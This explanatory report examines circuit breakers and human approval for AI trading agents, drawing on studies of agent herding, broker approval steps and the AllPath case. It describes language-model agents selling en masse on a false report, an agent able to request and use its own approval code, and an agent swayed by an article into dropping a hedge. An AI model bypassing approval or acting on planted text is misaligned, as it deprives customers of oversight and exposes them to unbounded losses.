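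Korea also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, that restricts only program trading, in which software buys or sells whole baskets of shares. If futures on the main index move by 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in the direction of the move for five minutes. Individual investors can continue to trade. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 sidecars in the main market and 32 in the smaller KOSDAQ market by late September. The totals for the crisis year of 2008 were 26 and 19.

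On 29 July, a sidecar began at around 10:55 a.m. with the KOSPI down more than 4.5%. The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp decline* (2026) attributes the fall to individual investors selling shares in large technology companies. The sidecar paused automated trading but left these investors free to keep selling, so it could do little about the fall. At 12:31 p.m. the full circuit breaker stopped the market (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

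Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, quotes critics who say orders pile up during the five-minute pause and then arrive all at once, and that investors rush to trade as the threshold approaches. Others think the market was overpriced and had to fall. The fact that most sidecars did not lead to a full halt isn't strong evidence that they work, since some followed price rises and most 5% falls would stop short of the 8% that triggers a full halt anyway.

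Price moves on KOSDAQ, the smaller market, hint that half an hour of halts doesn't always prevent an overreaction. On 15 October, KOSDAQ fell more than 7% despite a sidecar and a full halt. The next day it regained over 5% and triggered a sidecar for buying programs, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). Overnight news could also explain the rebound.

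In Hong Kong, when a major share moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues within a fixed band for five minutes instead of stopping. People get some time to reassess, and anyone who has to sell can still do so if there are buyers within the band.

### What people do during a halt

The best record of what people did in March 2020 covers the exchanges' own staff. Each time the index neared a 7% fall, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators. CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement. This took about a minute, and around 4,400 contracts traded during these delays across the four days. The staff were expecting the halt, were already on the phone and had no judgement to make. A trader who has to work out what is wrong would presumably need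 much longer.

Less is known about trading firms. Most exchanges let them enter and cancel orders throughout the halt. Some firms were initially unsure how the rules for orders and auctions differed between exchanges, so they may have spent part of the first halt working that out. The Working Group says experience soon reduced the problem.

All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, so some investors waited almost half an hour in total. The reopening auctions were fairly small, but on the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions combined were about as large as a normal opening auction in January. The five most active firms had a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening auctions in almost every group of securities. The recovery therefore depended heavily on a few firms, and the auction data don't show whether people at those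 firms changed anything.

None of these studies separates the effect of human reflection from the effect of new orders arriving. In the earlier auction example, if buyers enter orders for another 30,000 shares at up to $24 during the pause, the best match moves from $23.25 to $23.50. The auction produces the same price whether those orders come from a fund manager who has spent five minutes reading the news or from software that was going to buy that morning anyway.

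If halts help by letting new orders arrive, the exchange should accept orders throughout and reopen once buying and selling roughly balance. If they help by giving people time to think, staff need reliable information and enough time to use it. A five-minute halt would have been too short for Citigroup's trader, who took about ten minutes to notice the mistake, and even a 15-minute halt would not have given Knight's staff enough time to diagnose theirs.

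In March 2020, a Cboe exchange rejected new orders in its own listed securities until five minutes before a trading halt was scheduled to end, while other exchanges accepted orders from the start. Researchers could compare how accurately the two groups of securities were priced when they reopened, although the securities also differ in other ways. European records are more promising because firms must report whether a person or an algorithm made the investment decision behind a trade. Regulators could use these records to check whether people account for more of the trading in volatility auctions than in the minutes before, but the records would not show when those people made their decisions.

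### When one market stops and another stays open

A halt can stop a firm from hedging its risk. Suppose a market maker buys $1 million of an exchange-traded fund and wants to hedge by selling the shares the fund holds, but shares that make up 15% of the fund are paused. It can hedge only $850,000. If the paused shares reopen 10% lower, it loses $15,000, which may be more than it expected to earn from the trade. On a morning like that of 24 August 2015, the sensible response is to bid less for the fund, and the lower bid may cause another pause.

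When futures fall below the value of the shares in the index, some firms buy the futures and use programs to sell the shares. Korea's sidecar is designed to stop those share sales while futures trading continues. This gives the share market some protection, but it also takes away a group of buyers from anyone trying to sell futures.

Imperfect timing caused a smaller problem in American options markets. Exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the central price feed after the halts began on the four days in March 2020. A firm that had used one of those options as a hedge found out later that it had no protection. The exchanges cancelled the trades because of their timing, so the number of cancellations doesn't show whether halts prevent mistaken orders.

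The price limit on futures caused a bigger problem that month. Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight by their 5% limit and could not trade lower. Investors could no longer use them to gauge how far shares were likely to drop at the open, and anyone hedging by selling futures had to find a buyer at a price that was probably too high. In October 2020 CME widened the limit to 7%. It also began reopening futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares. This gives people a price to think about before the auctions, but futures traders can't hedge with shares during those five minutes.

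Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues for coordinating share and futures halts outside normal hours too. Optiver is a trading firm and would benefit from this, but the issue will soon become more pressing because American exchanges are due to start overnight share trading on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out price limits to protect trading in these hours. From 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., most shares can trade anywhere from 20% below the lower of two evening reference prices to 20% above the higher.

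Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches the edge of its price band overnight. The share's listing exchange can order a halt, for example when orders keep arriving outside the band, and it then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session. This gives everyone hours to think, but someone has to decide to order the halt when few experienced people are working.

The overnight limits for shares and futures don't match either. If bad news at 2 a.m. justified a 10% fall in the whole market, shares could trade at the new price, but the limit CME set in 2020 would stop futures from falling more than 7%. A market maker that bought shares at the lower price could try to hedge by selling futures at the limit, but would be unlikely to find a buyer.

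## How does the trade-off change when an AI agent makes the trading decisions?

Some AI agents take minutes to decide on a trade, so a quick human check adds little to the delay. Some also rewrite their own trading rules, and a person can often review such a change overnight without delaying any orders. Having a person approve each order is harder to justify, because approval can take much longer than the agent's decision and doesn't limit how much an approved order can lose.

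### How an agent differs from a fixed algorithm

A fixed algorithm turns numbers into orders using rules that people wrote and tested. An agent built on a language model, which is software that reads and writes text, can also read news and company filings, write out its reasons and then choose an order. It may respond differently to the same information a second time, because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

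An AI agent is harder to test before release than a fixed algorithm. Firms often test algorithms by replaying past crises, but a language model may have learned from its training data how the crisis ended. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three models a false news alert that hackers sent from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sold in only 28% of its decisions, and most of its other replies named the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the alert, it sold in 96%. A firm that tested only the original wording would have greatly overestimated the agent's ability to spot false news.

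An agent may also revise its own trading rules. European regulations require a person to review material changes to a live algorithm, but an agent that revises its rules every night could produce changes faster than a firm can test them.

### When approval adds little to a slow decision

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. All 15 have to wait for a language model to respond and for data to arrive, and in ten of them several agents also exchange messages before deciding. They timed only TradingAgents, the most widely used of these designs, in which models playing analysts, researchers and risk managers debate each trade. Its median decision time over five runs was more than 240 seconds, even with the fastest settings. They estimate that a suitable reaction time for daily trading is about 10 seconds.

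The effect of a further wait depends on how quickly the trade loses its value. The table applies the earlier halving formula to an agent that needs four minutes. The approval times of 20 minutes and two hours match the range recorded for a real agent, described below.

| Time for half the expected profit to disappear | Lost with no approval | Lost with a 1-minute approval | Lost with a 20-minute approval | Lost with a 2-hour approval |
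|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 94% | 97% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 10 minutes | 24% | 29% | 81% | Nearly all |
| 1 hour | 5% | 6% | 24% | 76% |
| 5 trading days | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4% |

The loss from a one-minute approval is at most about five percentage points in any row. Longer approvals hurt trades most when their value disappears over ten minutes to an hour, where the agent is fast enough to profit but the person isn't. If a newer agent needed only ten seconds to decide, a one-minute approval would take six times as long as the decision.

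A slow agent also can't stop its own trading quickly in an emergency. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs have published code, but none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that don't send orders to a broker, so whoever connects one to a real account has to add the limits.

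### AllPath, with and without approval of its changes

The most direct evidence on human approval comes from AllPath, a personal trading agent that one operator ran from August 2026. In *AllPath*, Zhang (2026) reports knowing of no earlier published account of the same live trading agent working both with and without human approval. AllPath traded in a paper account, with simulated money at real market prices. A second account mirrored the operator's real holdings but sent no orders.

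Each AllPath strategy is a text file containing a reason for the investment and a list of rules, such as selling everything if the price falls below $170. Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. After the market closes, a language model reviews the day and may propose a new version of a file. It can't place orders during this review, switch a strategy on or off, or give a strategy more freedom to trade without approval. The code also rejects a new version if the file has changed since the model read it.

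From 11 to 27 August, every revision from the nightly review waited for the operator. From then until 2 October, revisions took effect automatically once they passed the code's checks.

| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 2.5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Revisions proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Stopped by the code's checks | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
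| Time from proposal to outcome | Median 8.8 hours | About 2 minutes |

The large difference in speed probably did little harm, because an operator who approves an evening proposal before the market opens delays no trades. But some approvals used up trading time. Approval times ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, and the longest spanned a weekend. Since the market closes for only about 65 hours at a weekend, that delay must have used up at least one full day of trading.

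In both vetoes, the operator used judgement to reject a proposal with no error that code could have caught. Prices had risen, so AllPath's rules for buying after a fall could no longer trigger, and the agent proposed buying near the current price instead. The operator believed the rally in chip shares was part of a cycle and preferred to wait. Zhang doesn't report AllPath's returns, so it is unclear whether the operator's judgement was better than the agent's.

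During the nightly review, the agent also found a mistake that could have made a risk limit ineffective. One strategy expressed its target holding as a decimal (0.2 for 20% of the account), but some of its buying rules applied only while the holding was below 12. Since a holding can't exceed 1 on that scale, the limit could never stop a purchase. The operator approved the correction.

### What the operator later removed

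During the five weeks without approval, the agent added 19 rules. The operator removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days, through AllPath's chat channel, where revisions still needed approval. Zhang interprets this as oversight that was delayed rather than eliminated.

The 11 removals reflect fewer than 11 separate judgements, because on 31 August the agent added the same kind of exit rule to four strategies, and on 8 September the operator deleted all four rules. A removal also doesn't prove that the rule was wrong, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy for other reasons. The operator never restored the old version of a condition that the agent had modified.

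Even so, eight days is a long time for an unwanted rule to stay active. It is about 22 times the median wait for approval in the earlier period, and the rule can trigger a trade on any of those days. The earlier decision rule, which weighs the losses that a review prevents against the cost of delay, therefore supports requiring approval for changes to a slow strategy more strongly than for its orders. One bad change can cause several bad orders, and the review can take place when the market is closed.

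Approval also limits how many changes a person has to keep track of. The paper account alone received 32 automatic revisions in five weeks, more than twice the weekly rate of the agent's earlier proposals. Market conditions had also changed, so the absence of approval may not explain the increase.

### Orders that waited, and faults that only the operator noticed

Only 12 share orders went through AllPath's approval queue, and the operator approved 11. According to a note the agent wrote in its own memory, approval took roughly 20 to 120 minutes, but Zhang did not measure this range separately. The code also checks prices only every 15 to 60 minutes, which adds an average wait of around 8 to 30 minutes, so approval was often the longer delay.

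The agent's note gives two examples in a volatile share. A rule to sell above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, 1.1% worse than the threshold, and a rule to buy below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034, 0.4% worse. The agent then advised itself to treat its thresholds as zones extending about 1% on either side. This is reasonable for a patient strategy but would make the rules less precise if approvals became faster.

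AllPath's approval screen shows the price when the rule triggered, the current price and the difference between them. In Zhang's demonstration data, a rule to buy below $155 triggers at $154.62, but the share costs $164.15 by the time a person reviews the order. Without the current price, the reviewer could easily approve an order that no longer makes sense.

The operator was most useful in noticing faults that no approval request would have revealed. All four live strategies were in draft status for days, so the code was not checking their stop-losses, although every screen showed them as normal. AllPath also displayed an order's submission time as its execution time, which misled the operator for 17 hours.

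A third fault occurred during the weeks without approval. The broker's software reported that a request had succeeded but supplied no order number, and AllPath recorded a submitted order anyway. AllPath used up five single-use rules this way, on trades that never took place. The operator discovered this by reading the system's journal.

Missing stop-losses and imaginary orders lead to missed trades, and a person who only answers approval requests will never hear about them. Zhang responded mostly by improving the screens, for example by adding a permanent "not monitored" label.

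AllPath is a single case, and its operator is also the paper's first author, so the same person made and interpreted the decisions. No real money was at risk. Market conditions differed between the two periods, and the test ended a month before the sharp fall of 5 November. A safeguard that would have restored human approval after a large loss never triggered. Zhang does not claim that either arrangement was safer.

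### How far brokers and firms let agents trade

Retail brokers have moved faster than professional trading firms to let AI agents trade. Robinhood, an American broker with about 27 million funded customers, opened share trading to AI agents in May 2026 and later announced options trading by agents for all its American customers. It had more than 150,000 agent accounts by September, according to Wang and Saxena. Each agent account is separate from the customer's main account and has spending limits.

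Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, cite an industry review that found that seven of 14 brokers offered connections for AI agents. They also found 215 public software projects for trading options with agents, 198 of which dated from 2026. This count overstates actual use, because 129 of the projects appeared in the two weeks around a single programming competition.

Professional firms appear more cautious. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, believes that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). In April, she wrote in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the financial system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

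### Why approving an order doesn't cap its loss

Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems for trading options with AI, including eight that brokers provide. Seventeen can trade without a person having to approve each order. Ten of these have no approval step. In the other seven, the agent can complete the step itself, the step is off by default, or a setting removes it. At the broker tastytrade, an order needs a code from a trial run, but the same agent can request the code and use it.

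Thirteen of the 26 systems can incur unlimited losses, including all three that always require a person's approval. Two of those three are broker products, from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation.

An option shows clearly how an approved order can go wrong. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The seller receives a payment, the premium, and must supply the shares if the buyer exercises that right. If the seller doesn't own them, the loss when the share price ends above the strike is

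$$100 \times (S - K - c)$$

where $S$ is the final share price, $K$ is the strike and $c$ is the premium per share. With a strike of $100 and a premium of $2, the seller collects $200. If the share ends at $150, the seller loses $4,800, and at $300 the loss is $19,800. There is no upper limit because there is no limit on the share price.

The person decides whether to approve the order before anyone knows $S$. Refusing orders that look too risky may make a large loss less likely, but it can't limit the loss on an order they approve. Only the structure of the position, or a later control that closes it in time, can do that.

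A dangerous order can also look harmless. Wang and Saxena describe a trader who sells a put option, which obliges the trader to buy shares at $100, and buys another put that allows the trader to sell them at $95. The trader can lose at most $400 with both options, but up to $9,900 without the second. An agent might drop the second option after reading an article that calls such protection a needless expense. The customer would then see an ordinary-looking order that brings in a premium, but not the article that influenced the agent.

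An approval screen could help by showing the largest possible loss, as calculated by the broker. Wang and Saxena recommend this and also want brokers to reject any agent's order whose possible loss is unlimited or exceeds the account's cap. Only four of the 22 systems that can send orders enforce a maximum loss beforehand. Ten have some other limit outside the model, but a cap on size isn't enough, because a single uncovered call can lose an unlimited amount.

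In one small project, code sets the risk limit and selects trades with a limited loss. The language model only reviews these trades and can reject them. The two options in each trade go to the broker as a single order, so the broker can't execute one without the other.

These figures describe what each system's documents and code allow, not actual customer losses. Wang and Saxena chose nine of the 26 systems to illustrate different designs, so the totals don't represent the whole market. For the other 17, they included every system they found of each type, and 11 of these allow unlimited losses.

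### Do agents sell together under stress?

A person who approves one agent's order can't see what thousands of other agents are about to do. In their review of the academic designs, Wang and Saxena tested this danger in a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100 a share. They first recorded how three language models responded to price changes and to a false report that a company was under investigation. They then simulated hundreds of simple agents that made the same choices as the models, each holding 300 shares and deciding once every four minutes.

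All three models usually sold their entire holding on the false report. The table shows how far the price fell on average when 400 agents copied one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the sell programme and the crash, the shock comes from another trader's heavy selling.

| | False report | Ordinary sell programme | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
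| With an automatic freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With a second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

When the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the crash deepened to 35.9%. The five-minute pause that American exchanges apply to single shares never started after the false report, because the agents' orders arrived gradually enough to pull down the average price on which the pause depends.

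Wang and Saxena didn't simulate human approval, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares. If approvals spread their sales evenly over 100 minutes, the gap between the shortest and longest order delays in AllPath's note, about 20 shares would reach the market each second. The simulated buyers take 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, so they would absorb this flow at about $99.75. Spreading out the sales would prevent almost all of the 9.6% fall, even if nobody refused an order. In a real crisis, though, people might all approve at once after seeing the same headline, and an investor with a good reason to sell would still have to wait.

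The automatic freeze also blocks new orders in calm conditions. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, and 400 agents copying Gemini set it off 2.4 times an hour, so they spent about 24 minutes of every hour unable to place new orders. A looser threshold reduced the freezes to 1.5 an hour. When the loss limit sold an agent's shares instead of stopping it from trading, each sale triggered others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

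The simulation assumes that the share has a known value and that buyers never leave. In May 2010 many real buyers did leave, so a freeze might work less well in practice. The agents were also much simpler than a full trading system. The results are good evidence that similar agents can cause a crash under plausible conditions, but they don't show how likely a crash is.

*Project Logos*, which the Bank for International Settlements announced in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, may provide better evidence (BIS, 2026). Language-model agents will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to the project's poster (BIS, *Project Logos*), researchers will compare them with rule-based agents, look for causes of correlated behaviour and examine whether agents amplify stress. The project was still under way at its last published update in June, with a report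 planned but no findings yet on whether such agents herd.

### Should a person approve every action?

Breeden told a central bankers' conference in June 2026 that keeping a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing payments as well as trading, and an agent that buys groceries and books holidays may act too often for its owner to approve everything. Her remark doesn't rule out human approval of a few large trades or of changes to an agent's rules.

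The Bank of England's AI Consortium is a group of experts from finance, technology and universities. Its members similarly observed that many firms rely on human approval, but that this may not be practical everywhere (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, June 2026). They suggested more simulation exercises to find out how systems respond to unexpected information, and one working group stressed keeping agents' actions within clearly defined limits.

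Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that he saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but he named herding as a possible danger (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If the Bank found a problem, Hall expected it to raise its concerns with the firms involved before going to regulators. That approach might work if trading strategies gradually became more alike, but it would be too slow for a crash that lasts minutes.

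The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, leaves firms considerable freedom. Its June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026), proposed 12 non-binding practices. One is to match human oversight to how important, risky, autonomous and explainable each use of AI is. The final guidance, published in October, also contains 12 practices, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026).

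The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the consultation's advice on oversight responds to the limits of human review at scale. Using one AI system to check another would save time, but the two may make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. A second model that reads the same false headline may therefore protect much less than a second person with other sources.

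Some people who build these systems still want a person involved in the decisions. Zhang argues that code should enforce limits and consistency, while a person should judge questions such as whether an investment idea still makes sense. AllPath's vetoes illustrate the argument, though they don't show that the person's judgement improved the results. Zhang's position is compatible with Breeden's if people review strategies and rule changes while code handles individual orders.

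### Kill switches for AI agents

Breeden also raised the possibility of safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market rather than at a single firm if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, not as a proposal.

The February edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records some members' concern that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example by shutting down a system in a way that also blocks payments across the financial system. In trading, a kill switch could similarly leave a fund unable to complete a hedge or raise cash. Members also discussed how AI agents may leave less time to use kill switches and circuit breakers.

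A switch that stopped only AI agents would do less damage, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents. An order from a retail customer's agent may look just like one the customer typed. South Korea's sidecar has a related weakness because it leaves individual investors free to sell. Stopping the agents could also remove buyers. In Wang and Saxena's tests, Gemini often bought after the price fell if it had just acquired its shares.

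Many firms may not be ready to stop even their own models. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software, in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

AllPath has a milder switch. If the account falls more than a set percentage below its peak value, the agent can still propose new rules, but the operator must again approve them. Existing rules keep running, so stop-losses still work. The weakness is that a large loss is most likely in a volatile market, when waiting for approval costs the most money.
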